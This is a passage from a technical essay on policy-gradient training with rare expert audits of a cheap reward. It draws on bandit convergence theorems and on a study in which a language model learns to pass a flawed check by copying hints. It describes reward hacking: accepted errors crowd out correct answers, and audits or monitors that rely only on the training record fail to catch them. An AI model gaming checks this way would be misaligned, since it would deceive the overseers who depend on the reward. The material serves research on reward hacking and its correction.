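Now set b to −1. This has the same effect as paying 2 for the better arm and 1 for the worse one. Both numbers are positive, so the policy reinforces whichever arm it draws. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at q = 0.5, a series of draws of the worse arm looks like this:

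| Draws of the worse arm so far | q | Change in θ if the next draw is the better arm | Change in θ if it is the worse arm | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +2.0 | −1.00 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | +3.7 | −0.68 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | +10.7 | −0.55 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 0.01 | +81.3 | −0.51 | +0.5 |

The average stays right because the correction grows enough to offset the shrinking chance of receiving it, much as dividing by the audit probability does in the audited reward. But the policy receives the correction only if it draws the better arm. After seven draws of the worse arm in a row, the chance that it will ever draw the better arm is only about 3%. Starting from q = 0.5, the chance that it draws the worse arm at every step forever is about 24%.

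Chung and colleagues prove that this chance is above zero for every negative baseline and every fixed step size. They also ran the bandit 100 times for 200 steps with a baseline of −1. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse arm. The average of θ over all possible runs still rises by the same amount at every step because the successful runs raise it, but this doesn't help the runs that have failed.

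A different baseline removes the problem in this bandit. With b anywhere between 0 and 1, drawing the worse arm lowers its probability, so every possible update moves θ in the right direction. Variance alone doesn't explain the failure. In a three-armed bandit from the same paper, the direction of the updates matters more than their variance. The baseline with the lowest variance can lead to the wrong arm, while another with higher variance always leads to the right one.

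The researchers found the same pattern in a task with many steps. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach the best of three goals, passing less valuable ones on the way. Low baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster, and the agent tended to get stuck on worse routes. With the lowest baseline, it eventually could not reach any goal in time. With higher baselines, the policy kept more entropy and the agent earned more reward, but it didn't fully converge to the best route either.

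### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure of commitment that can be calculated for any algorithm. Suppose the policy draws the same action a at every step, forever. The algorithm reinforces a each time, and the total probability of all other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks. The *committal rate* κ(a) is the supremum of the powers α for which this probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps. It is zero if the probability does not shrink and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

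Their main theorem is that an algorithm that samples from its own policy can converge to the best action *almost surely* (with probability 1) only if κ(a) ≤ 1 for every worse action a that has nonzero probability at the start.

The limit is 1 because of how probabilities multiply. The chance of drawing a at every step is the product of its probabilities at all the steps. If the remainder is 1/t, the product from the second step to step T is

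(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

which goes to zero, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If the remainder is 1/t², the product is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

and half of all runs never try anything else.

The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. When the policy draws action a, the logit of a rises by η(1 − π(a)) times the reward, so the updates shrink as a becomes more likely. The natural gradient raises the logit by at least a fixed amount at every draw, so the total probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. Suppose two arms start with equal probabilities, the learning rate is 0.1, and the policy draws an arm with a reward of 1 a thousand times in a row. The other arm's probability falls to about 0.005 under the plain gradient and to less than 10⁻⁴³ under the natural gradient.

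The factor π(a) that causes plateaus is thus closely related to what prevents permanent commitment, and the 2021 paper proves a general version of this trade-off. The result covers algorithms for which drawing the best action never hurts that action, and which commit to some worse action as quickly as to the best one. Such an algorithm can't both reach the best action almost surely and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. It could avoid the trade-off if it were given the size of the best reward in advance, but that is close to being given the best action.

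A committal rate of at most 1 is necessary but not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. The analysis assumes positive rewards without noise, so it does not directly cover a reward that random audits can turn into −999.

Mei and colleagues suggest that practical methods such as PPO inherit the natural gradient's risk, which would explain why the same method can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. They propose training several policies independently and keeping the best. If one run fails 22% of the time, three independent runs all fail only about 1% of the time. When audits are rare, though, choosing the best run is difficult because the cheap signal may score a run that has settled on a false positive highest. The choice would therefore need additional expert verdicts.

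### What almost-sure convergence guarantees

Two later papers by Mei and several of the same co-authors strongly support the plain softmax gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that it reaches the best arm almost surely, even with noisy rewards and a constant learning rate, if that rate is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves the same result for any constant learning rate. Neither proof needs an entropy bonus or any other help with exploration.

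For the plain gradient, this answers the argument from Chung and colleagues. An unbiased update can lead to permanent commitment, but the plain gradient, which is the simplest algorithm, does not.

The 2025 proof starts by showing that the policy can't draw only one arm forever. If it did, the other arms' total probability over all future steps would be finite, because otherwise the policy would certainly draw one of them again. But that total limits how far the favoured arm's logit can rise, since each rise is proportional to the other arms' combined probability at that step. All logits would therefore stay bounded, every arm's probability would stay above some fixed positive value, and the policy would draw every arm infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

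The policy therefore keeps drawing at least two arms. Its average reward eventually lies between the average rewards of the worst and best of these arms, so the worst one becomes less likely on average. Repeating the argument eliminates the worse arms one at a time. A similar argument by contradiction shows that the policy can't stop drawing the best arm.

The proofs rely on several assumptions:

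- **Separate logits.** Each arm has its own logit. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to logits that are linear functions of given features, under conditions on those features, but this is still far from a neural network.
- **No ties.** No two arms have the same average reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a language model has an enormous number of tied outputs. The researchers believe that the result holds without this condition but have not proved it.
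- **Bounded rewards.** All rewards lie between −R and R for some fixed R. An audited reward satisfies this for any fixed audit probability p, with R of about 1/p.
- **The plain update.** The brake works because updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In the 2021 paper, a variant that rescales every gradient to the same length has an infinite committal rate. AdamW's rescaling may weaken the brake too, although that paper does not analyse it.

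Mei and colleagues show in the 2023 paper that if two arms are equally good and better than average, the expected update favours the one that is already more likely, until that arm has nearly all the probability. If the cheap signal rewards two answers equally and only an expert could tell them apart, the policy may have dropped one before an expert sees either.

Even where every assumption holds, the theorem is about the limit of infinitely many steps. It sets no deadline, so a policy that spends the first billion steps on the wrong arm is compatible with it. The 2023 paper does give a rate for small learning rates, an expected shortfall of at most C/t after t steps, with

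C = 80 K^(3/2) R³ / (Δ² E[c²])

K is the number of arms, Δ is the smallest difference between their average rewards, and c is the best arm's lowest probability during the run. Nobody knows c in advance, and it can't be higher than the best arm's starting probability. For two arms with rewards of 1 and 0, where the best arm starts with a probability of 0.005, C is at least 9 million. The shortfall can't exceed 1 in this bandit, so the formula gives no information about the first 9 million steps. Because of the factor R³, an audited reward with p = 0.001 would make C a billion times larger.

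Training may take less time than a loose upper bound allows, but the same paper also proves that some delay is unavoidable. In some bandit problems, the policy's shortfall stays at or above 90% of its maximum possible value for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability. In simulations with ten arms, where the best arm started with a probability of 0.02 or 0.03, the policy found it only after a long plateau.

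The simulations in *Small steps no more* show that the plain gradient works well with large learning rates but becomes unreliable at very large ones. They used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and ran each learning rate ten times for a million steps. The earlier theorem would have allowed a learning rate of about 0.00007. With rates of 1 and 10, all runs quickly found the best arm. With a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from it at the end, and with 1,000, three in ten were. These policies had put nearly all their probability on a worse arm. The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not explain how the learning rate affects convergence.

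How much the logits change depends on the learning rate multiplied by the reward. For a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of −999, this product has a magnitude of about 100, so the learning rates in these simulations are less unusual than they look for a policy that trains on audited rewards.

### From the limit to a finite run

A more useful measure for a finite run is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues calculated regret for the plain softmax gradient with two arms, equal starting probabilities and rewards between −1 and 1. They also report a potential problem with the 2023 paper's regret result and offer a fix for two arms.

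If the learning rate is somewhat smaller than the difference Δ between the arms' average rewards, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, regret over a million steps is at most about 120, whereas a policy that always chose the worse arm would have a regret of 100,000. This guarantee holds for a finite run, and it shows that an unbiased but noisy reward need not cause serious trouble.

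If the learning rate is larger than about Δ, the guarantee no longer holds. In the paper's example, one arm gives a reward of +1 or −1, averaging 0.1, and the other always gives 0. An early series of −1s can push the better arm's probability so low that the policy probably won't draw it again before the run ends. With a learning rate of 1, regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.9, where T is the number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a run a thousand times longer would at best halve the average loss per step. The policy still converges almost surely. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports the same contrast in a continuous-time model, where the policy converges at any fixed learning rate but the proof of logarithmic regret requires a small one.

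A developer would therefore have to know roughly how much better the best behaviour is before choosing a learning rate. But that difference is one of the things the rare audits are supposed to reveal. If the developer's estimate is too high, some runs may fail, and if it is too low, every run is slower than necessary.

More arms make the condition stricter. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time approximation in which two arms are nearly equally good and many others are much worse. The policy quickly abandons the bad arms, but their probability isn't split equally between the two good ones. Unless the learning rate is of the order of Δ² or smaller, one of the good arms, selected at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad arms are negligible.

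If the slightly worse arm wins, the policy is left choosing between two arms from a very bad starting point. Sampling noise put it there, and it stays there because an unlikely action has a small gradient. The theorem applies only if the number of arms grows with the logarithm of the run's length, so with a fixed number of arms the policy may eventually recover. But each additional arm multiplies the length of run for which the theorem predicts failure, and a language model has vastly more possible outputs than any of these bandits has arms.

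## Does a correct average reward lead to a correct policy?

The bandit results leave room for an optimistic view of audited rewards. The plain gradient reaches the best arm in the end even when its rewards are noisy, and an audited reward is a noisy version of the expert's reward. Spelled out, the optimistic argument has four steps:

1. At every policy, the audited reward has the same average as the expert's reward.
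2. The average update therefore points uphill on the expert's objective.
3. Random deviations from the average update cancel out before the policy has moved far.
4. The policy keeps producing the better behaviour, so audits keep revealing that it is better.

If all four are true, training reaches the best policy. The first two follow from how the audited reward is constructed, as long as the update is linear in the reward. The other two concern timing and can fail even when the average reward is exactly right.

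### What the average update guarantees

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the first two steps for policies that train on the scores of a learned reward model. It shows that noise with an average of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient unbiased. For a task with a single decision, the noise adds at most σ²W²/K to the variance of an update averaged over K rollouts, where σ² is the variance of the noise and W² is the average squared length of ∇log π. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution on every rollout. The distribution of audit noise varies between rollouts, since the noise is zero wherever the two verdicts agree, but the gradient is still unbiased, and the bound still holds if σ² is the largest noise variance of any rollout.

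A systematic error is different. If B is the average amount by which the reward is too high under the current policy, then the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is

(variance of one rollout's estimate)/K + ‖∇B‖²

and no number of rollouts reduces the second term. A policy that trains on the cheap signal alone is in this position. Random audits turn the systematic error into noise, which averaging can remove, but only if the average contains enough audits.

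Updates that point uphill on average also don't guarantee that training reaches the best policy. The standard theorems about stochastic gradients guarantee convergence to a stationary point, where the average update is zero. As *Small steps no more* points out, this is not enough for a softmax policy, because it has several stationary points. A policy that is nearly certain of any one action, good or bad, has an average update close to zero.

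Nor does the uphill direction always favour the best action over its rivals. Lattimore shows that the gap between the logit of the best action and that of a rival a changes on average at the rate

η × [π(a) Δ(a) + (π(best) − π(a)) × R]

where η is the learning rate, Δ(a) is how much worse the rival is, and R is the policy's current shortfall in average reward. With two actions this is always positive. With more than two, it can be negative if the rival is more likely than the best action and the policy is still doing badly overall. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0 and have probabilities of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.59. The exact gradient raises the logit of the best action by 0.016η and that of the second-best by 0.232η. Both become more likely at the expense of the worthless one, and the expected reward rises, but the best action falls further behind its main rival.

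### An example with two actions

A hand calculation with two actions, not a published experiment, shows what can go wrong with the timing. A policy chooses between actions H and G, each with its own logit, and starts at 50/50. The learning rate is 0.1 and the audit probability p is 0.001. The policy updates after every rollout with the plain gradient, without a baseline, clipping or normalization.

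The proxy signal gives H a reward of 1 and G a reward of 0. The expert prefers G by 1, which can happen in two ways. In case A, the expert values H at −1 and G at 0, so the proxy signal has a false positive on H. In case B, the expert values H at 1 and G at 2, so it has a false negative on G.

| Case | Action | Cheap | Expert | Reward without audit | Reward with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1,999 |
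| A | G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | G | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2,000 |

Until an audit brings a correction, the two cases are identical. Let x be the logit of H minus the logit of G, which is also the logarithm of π(H)/π(G). Whenever the policy produces H, the reward of 1 raises x by 0.2 × π(G). When it produces G, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The average rise per rollout is therefore 0.2 × π(H) π(G), and since π(H) π(G) = 1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ), adding up these small changes over t rollouts gives

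eˣ + 2x − e⁻ˣ = 0.2t

After 1,000 rollouts, x is 5.24 and G has a probability of about 0.5%. The chance that no audit has occurred by then is 37%, the same as for any stretch of 1,000 rollouts.

### Case A: audits find the mistake

In case A, the policy now produces H almost every time, and H is the action that needs correcting. An audit of H arrives about once in a thousand rollouts. Its reward of −1,999 lowers x by 400 × π(G), which is now only 2.1, because the plain gradient shrinks updates when the policy is nearly certain, even if they are corrections. The audit therefore raises the probability of G from 0.5% to about 4%.

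A second audit has a much larger effect because G is now eight times as likely. There is a 29% chance that it comes within about 340 rollouts, which is soon enough to make G the more likely action. If it comes later, the non-expert signal has undone too much of the first correction, and the policy needs another audit. A first audit within about the first 490 rollouts would have been enough by itself.

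The switch to G does not always last. If the second audit followed the first immediately, x would fall to about −13, and the cheap signal would take some three million rollouts to bring H back to even odds. If it came 100 rollouts later, x would fall to only about −5.6, and H would return to even odds after roughly 1,350 rollouts. From there, as at the start of the run, there is about a one-in-eight chance that an audit lands on H within the first 150 or so rollouts, early enough to suppress H for more than a million. A run may switch between G and H several times, but audits keep landing on H as long as the run favours it.

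The digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues is a realistic example similar to case A, since the automatic check accepted wrong answers but rejected no right ones. Their correction used audits of accepted answers. When they audited a quarter of those answers, 95.2% of the trained model's answers on test prompts were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all accepted answers. An audit probability of 0.25 is far higher than 0.001, but the mistakes were easy to find by auditing because the model made many of them.

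### Case B: audits confirm the wrong choice

In case B, the cheap signal is right about H, so an audit of H produces a correction of zero and the policy keeps drifting as before. Only an audit of G can help. Its reward of 2,000 would lower x by up to 400 and make G practically certain. But G can be audited only when the policy produces it, which happens less and less often.

By the time the gap reaches x, the policy has produced G an expected 5 × (x + 1 − e⁻ˣ) times. This is about 31 after a thousand rollouts. After a million it is only about 66, so the chance that G has never been audited is 0.999⁶⁶, or 94%. In those runs, the policy settles on an action worth 1 even though an action worth 2 was available.

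The average update is nevertheless correct, and it is the same in both cases. The cheap signal raises x by 0.2 × π(H) π(G) per rollout on average, and the audits lower it by 0.4 × π(H) π(G). The difference is in how the audits deliver their share. When G has a probability of 0.5%, they do it as follows:

| Case | Audits that carry a correction | Effect of one on x |
|---|---|---|
| A | one in about 1,000 rollouts | −2.1 |
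| B | one in about 190,000 rollouts | −398 |

Multiplying frequency by effect gives −0.0021 per rollout in both rows. In case A, a run soon receives several small corrections. In case B, a run usually receives none, and the average is right only because a few runs receive a very large correction.

In case B, 97% of runs have x at +5.2 after 1,000 rollouts, a strong preference for H. The other 3% have had an audit of G, and their x averages about −334. These few runs bring the average over all possible runs to about −5.2, which correctly favors G, but someone who trains one model will most likely get one that strongly prefers H.

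The audits would also look reassuring. In a million rollouts the expert examines about a thousand outputs, and in a typical run all of them are H, on which the expert and the cheap signal agree exactly. A developer might well conclude that the cheap signal is reliable. That is true of the outputs the policy produces, but the audits contain no evidence about an action the policy has almost stopped taking.

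Restricting audits to outputs that the cheap signal accepts, as Moya and colleagues do, would make case B hopeless, because G would have no chance of an audit. To show why their guarantee depends on there being no false negatives, they write the probability of a correct answer as

correct = accepted − wrongly accepted + wrongly rejected

If the check never rejects correct answers, correctness must rise when wrongly accepted answers decrease and total acceptance doesn't. Otherwise, correctness can fall even as wrongly accepted answers decrease, because the correct answers that the check rejects may decrease faster.

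### How long the policy has to wait

The expert examines a given behaviour only if the policy produces it and the random draw selects it for audit. If the behaviour's probability stays constant, the average waiting time for its first audit, in rollouts, is

1/(p × probability of the behaviour)

This is an average, and 37% of runs still have not been audited after that many rollouts. A run needs three times as many rollouts to have a 95% chance of being audited.

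The waiting time keeps growing as a behaviour loses probability. The table shows case B for runs in which G has not yet been audited.

| Rollouts so far | Probability of G | Times the policy has produced G | Average wait for an audit of G at this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4% | 18 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 31 | 190,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.050% | 43 | 2 million |
| 100,000 | 0.0050% | 54 | 20 million |
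| 1,000,000 | 0.00050% | 66 | 200 million |

After about a thousand rollouts, the probability of G is close to 5/t, where t is the number of rollouts so far. The expected wait is therefore always about 200 times the length of the run so far. The factor of 200 is twice the learning rate divided by p, so more frequent audits or smaller steps would reduce it.

The formula also applies to behaviours that are rare from the beginning. Suppose only one in a million of a language model's rollouts solves a problem in the way an expert would prize. If experts audit each rollout with probability 0.001, the average wait before they see that solution is a billion rollouts, even if training never makes it rarer.

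### One audit can commit the policy to a mediocre action

Auditing an undervalued action does not always help, so the trouble is not just a lack of audits. Suppose we add a third action, M, to case B, with a reward of 0 from the cheap signal and 0.5 from the expert. H and G keep their rewards, and all three actions start with a probability of 1/3.

An audit of M gives it a reward of 0.5/0.001 = 500. If this happens on the first rollout, the update raises the logit of M by 33.3 and lowers the other two by 16.7. The resulting logit gap of 50 leaves H and G with probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻²² each. From then on the policy produces M, which earns 0 without an audit and another 500 with one, so no later reward for M lowers its probability. A single accurate verdict therefore makes the policy keep producing M, which the expert ranks lowest of the three actions.

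The corrections do reflect the expert's values. An audit of G would bring a reward of 2,000, four times as much as an audit of M, and over many audits this difference would favour G. But the steps are so large that the policy converges on whichever option is audited first, and even the reward of 500 for M is more than enough to cause this.

The policy is equally likely to produce G and M until one of them is audited, so each has the same chance of being audited first. Over a million rollouts, it produces each about 49 times. In about 91% of runs, neither is audited and the policy ends on H. In the remaining 9%, it is as likely to end on M as on G.

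Mei and colleagues describe a "vicious circle" of sampling and updating for the natural gradient. The plain gradient's shrinking steps normally protect it from this circle, but here the jump happens in a single step, before the shrinking can have any effect.

### Smaller steps and larger batches

The best defence of the claim that deviations cancel over time is that a learning rate of 0.1 is far too high for rewards of 2,000. This defence succeeds in the two-action example.

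*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* says how small the steps have to be in a continuous-time model with normally distributed noise. Its guarantee of logarithmic regret requires a learning rate below

2Δ/(number of actions × variance of the reward)

for every worse action, where Δ is the difference in average reward from the best action and the variance is that of the noisier of the two. In both case A and case B, Δ is 1 and the variance is 2² × 0.999/0.001, or 3,996. The learning rate therefore has to be below 0.00025, which is 400 times smaller than in the example. The variance is roughly proportional to 1/p, so the safe learning rate shrinks in proportion to p. Audits that are ten times rarer call for steps that are ten times smaller.

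With a learning rate of 0.0001, an audit of G at even odds in case B lowers x by 0.2 instead of 200. Such an audit comes about once in 2,000 rollouts, and in between the cheap signal raises x by only about 0.1. By the time the cheap signal alone could push G down to 27%, G would have had about eight audits on average, compared with 0.008 at the original learning rate. The theorem limits the expected loss over a million rollouts to about 49,000, whereas a policy that always chose H would lose a million. Audited rewards arrive in rare jumps and are not normally distributed, so these figures are a guide for the example, not a guarantee.

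Larger batches have nearly the same effect. Averaging 1,000 rollouts and taking one step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the policy about as far as 1,000 separate steps at 0.0001, provided the policy changes little in between. A batch of this size contains one audit on average. The audit noise in a batch of K rollouts has a variance of

(expert − cheap)² × (1 − p)/(pK)

for rollouts of the same kind, and pK is the expected number of audits. A batch of 10,000 rollouts with p = 0.001 is thus about as noisy as one of 1,000 with p = 0.01, since both contain about ten audits. Adding rollouts reduces audit noise only by adding audits.

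Timor and colleagues ask more generally whether to spend a fixed budget on many noisy scores or fewer accurate ones. In their analysis, the best choice minimises the product of the cost of scoring a rollout and the variance of the noise. If audits are random and experts are the only cost, this product hardly changes with p while p is small. The noise in a single batch therefore depends little on whether a developer spreads the same number of audits over many rollouts or few.

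A smaller learning rate slows learning. If the rewards differ by 1, the policy needs about 540 rollouts at the original learning rate to become 99% certain of the action it is learning. At 0.0001 it needs about 540,000, during which the expert carries out about 540 audits. *Small steps no more* raises the possibility of increasing the learning rate over time, because small rates did better early in its simulations and large ones did better near the end. With audited rewards, this would make sense only after enough audits to show which action the policy should be learning.

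Clipping the rewards limits the size of the corrections, but it can reverse the direction of the average update. If every reward is clipped to between -10 and 10, the average reward of G in case B falls from 2 to 0.01, while H still earns 1. In case A, the average for H becomes 0.989, above the 0 that G earns. The average update then points towards H in both cases. The cap would have to be at least about 1,000 to preserve the right direction, and a reward of 1,000 is still very large for a learning rate of 0.1.

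The defence is also weaker when there are many actions. As the number of actions grows, the permitted learning rate falls and one term in the regret bound grows exponentially. The guarantee can therefore be consistent with Lattimore's negative result about two nearly equal actions, because that result requires so many actions that the exponential term makes the bound too large to rule out failure.

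Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, carries his positive result over to ordinary discrete updates. The learning rate has to be at most of the order of

Δ_min²/(Δ_max × log n)

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest differences from the best action and n is the length of the run. He calls this requirement "disappointing". If the best behaviour is only slightly better than the next, the square makes the steps extremely small, and the regret bound grows as the learning rate falls. A language model has a vast number of possible outputs, many of them nearly equal in value, so neither theorem gives a usable learning rate for one.

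Small steps can preserve a good behaviour's initial probability, but even without noise, they don't hasten the audit of a behaviour that the policy rarely produces. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, the wait for an audit is a billion rollouts at any learning rate.

### Longer training

Someone who can't reduce the learning rate that far might train for longer instead. The theorem on almost-sure convergence supports the claim that the policy keeps producing the better behaviour, and the two-action example satisfies the theorem's conditions.

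The theorem holds in case B because the probability of G falls like 5/t, and the sum of 5/t over all future rollouts is infinite. The policy therefore produces G infinitely often, and with probability 1 the expert eventually audits it. But the sum grows only with the logarithm of t, so ten times as many rollouts add about 11.5 appearances of G and raise the chance of an audit by only about one percentage point.

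The policy has to produce G about 693 times to have a 50% chance of an audit. At the rate in the table, this takes roughly 3 × 10⁶⁰ rollouts, so the theorem is correct about this policy, but no one could run the training long enough to benefit from it.

Restarting would work much better than continuing. About half of the chance of auditing G in the first million rollouts comes from the first thousand, when G is still fairly common. Twenty-three separate runs of a thousand rollouts each, or 23,000 rollouts in all, would have a slightly better than even chance of including at least one audit of G.

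Mei and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction between "weak" and "strong" exploration. In their terms, the plain gradient achieves weak exploration, meaning that the policy concentrates on the best action in the limit. They leave strong exploration, which requires the best possible rates in finite time, for future work. A policy that depends on rare audits needs strong exploration, because the better behaviour has to stay common enough for an expert to see it before the training budget runs out.

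## How a cheap signal reinforces a wrong behaviour

In the two-action example, each action had its own logit. But a language model's logits all depend on the same parameters, so an update on one prompt also changes its behaviour on other prompts.

Let z_i be the model's preference on prompt i, for example the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. If the reward on prompt j pushes z_j upwards with strength F_j, the parameters move by η F_j ∇z_j, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the preference on prompt i then changes by

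Δz_i ≈ η × F_j × (∇z_i · ∇z_j)

The product of the two gradients is large when both preferences depend on the same parameters in the same way. Suppose that many prompts contain a hint, and that the cheap signal accepts answers copied from the hint. Rewarding copying on one prompt makes it more likely on the others. The policy then copies more often and is rewarded more often, which makes copying more likely still. Even if copying was only somewhat common at the start, the policy can end up doing it on every prompt. Expert corrections also spread across prompts, but there are far fewer of them when audits are rare.

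### When accepted errors gain on correct responses

Moya and colleagues work out when this feedback favours errors. They keep the automatic check fixed and sort responses into three groups: correct responses, with probability c; *accepted errors* (the check's false positives), with probability w; and rejected responses, with probability r. They assume the check has no false negatives, so it accepts every correct response. The probability of acceptance is then a = c + w, and the share of errors among accepted responses is s = w/a.

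Both accepted groups earn a reward of 1, so the training objective contains no preference between them. Which group gains depends on how the parameters connect them. For each group, let v be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. With exact gradients and very small steps, the log-odds log(w/c) change at the rate

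a(1 − a) × [ (v_w − v_c) · (v_c − v_r) + s × |v_w − v_c|² ]

The error share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call the first term *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It can be negative, but it is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It arises because errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. A larger share therefore increases their contribution, which pushes the share up further, although the vectors also change during training and may stop the growth.

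Since c = a(1 − s), correctness can rise even as the error share grows, provided acceptance rises fast enough. It falls once the loss from the larger error share exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

The simplest case has one prompt and one response of each kind, each with its own logit. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2s, so errors gain whenever s is above one half. The rate simplifies to

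(1 − a) × (w − c)

which is positive whenever errors are more common than correct responses. As with two equally good arms in a bandit, the plain gradient favours whichever response is already more likely.

The following hand calculation starts with 30% correct responses, 40% accepted errors and 30% rejected responses, and uses exact gradients with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
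|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| about 80 | 91% | 35% | 56% |
| about 660 | 99% | 28% | 71% |
| about 17,400 | 99.97% | 10% | 90% |

At first, correct responses and accepted errors both become more common as rejected responses become rarer, so correctness improves. Once few rejected responses remain, the errors grow at the expense of correct responses, and in the limit they replace them entirely. Most of the loss in correctness happens after acceptance has reached 99%, when a developer watching the cheap reward would think that training had finished. If correct responses had started out more common than accepted errors, they would have taken over in the same way, and the boundary between the two outcomes is where the groups are equally common.

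The boundary can lie elsewhere when prompts share parameters. Moya and colleagues simulated a bandit with eight prompts and 48 responses per prompt, 16 from each group. Four numbers describe each response, and the policy has four weights, shared across all prompts. Acceptance starts at two thirds. Here the initial leakage is −1 and the initial hack bias is 4s, so errors gain from the start if they make up more than a quarter of accepted responses.

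| Initial error share | Leakage + hack bias | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 | rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 + 2.0 = +1.0 | fell throughout |

Acceptance rose in all three cases. At an initial share of 0.3, correct responses outnumbered errors by more than two to one, yet the ratio of errors to correct responses still rose. Replacing the four weights with a small neural network produced the same three patterns.

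Rejected responses also affect the outcome. Moya and colleagues held the initial share at 0.3 and changed only the features of responses that the check rejects. Correctness rose briefly and then fell in one version, but rose throughout in another. Two runs can therefore start with the same acceptance and the same number of errors and still end in different basins, and auditing only accepted responses would not reveal the difference beforehand.

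All these calculations use exact gradients, so sampling noise can't cause the results. They assume that the policy trains on the cheap signal alone, as a policy with rare audits does between audits.

### Why the training record can't separate errors from correct answers

Developers have no general method for noticing the growing error share and correcting it without an expert. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot show whether accepted errors exist, and that even a developer who knows they exist cannot, in general, tell from the record which responses they are.

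The proof takes any assignment of "correct" and "wrong" to the accepted responses and reverses it. The training record is the same under both assignments, so a monitor that uses only this record must make the same prediction about a given response, and that prediction is wrong under one of the assignments. If the monitor or the training is random, the monitor's error probability is at least one half under one of the two assignments.

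The same swap shows that no automatic remedy based on the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses. An update that makes errors rarer under one assignment makes correct responses rarer under the other. This applies to a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and also to an entropy bonus, since the policy's probabilities are part of the record. Such terms may still help on a particular task.

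Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. Without the penalty, training reduced errors at every recorded time under one labelling and never under the reversed one. With the largest penalty they tried, training never reduced errors under the first labelling and reduced them less than a quarter of the time under the reversed one. The penalty therefore changed which labelling showed a reduction in errors, but it was impossible to tell from the record which labelling was true.

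The theorem does not rule out using outside knowledge. Someone who understands the task may be able to reject the reversed labelling after reading a few answers, which is roughly what an expert does in an audit.

### A correction based on audits

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to use audits of accepted responses to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes errors more likely, then subtract it from the update. Because correct responses and errors share parameters, the subtraction can make both rarer, as it did at first in one of the bandit experiments.

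Their *projected audit correction* first removes the part of that direction that would change acceptance. At the current policy, acceptance then keeps growing at the same rate as it would without the correction. Since a = c + w, any probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct responses. If the correction outweighs the cheap reward's push towards errors, errors become rarer and correct responses more common.

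The theorem about this correction assumes complete coverage. At every point in training, the set of audited responses must include every accepted error that the policy has any chance of producing. With a further assumption that the correction stays strong enough, the error share after time t is at most

s(0) × e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the weight of the correction, κ measures how strongly it acts for a given error share, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The initial error share decays, but steady pressure towards errors can keep some in place.

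Auditing only some of the errors can be enough if they resemble the others, because the correction then spreads through the shared parameters. In the bandits, the final probability of errors fell as the audited fraction rose, and with the neural network it came close to zero. Errors remained common when the audited fraction was small. Auditing accepted responses at random means that none is permanently excluded, but the correction from a single batch may still point the wrong way.

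The language-model experiment uses the digit task with a check on the last two digits only. The prompt gives the model, Qwen2-0.5B, six digits and a lookup table that maps each possible input digit to a pair of digits. It also includes a hint in which only the last pair is correct, so the model can pass the check by copying it. Moya and colleagues first finetuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then trained it for 20 rounds with 16 responses each, using five random seeds. The results table shows averages on test prompts for one of two starting mixtures.

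| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

Errors were already more common than correct responses at the start, and with every seed, GRPO alone increased their share until almost all responses were errors. From the other starting mixture, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

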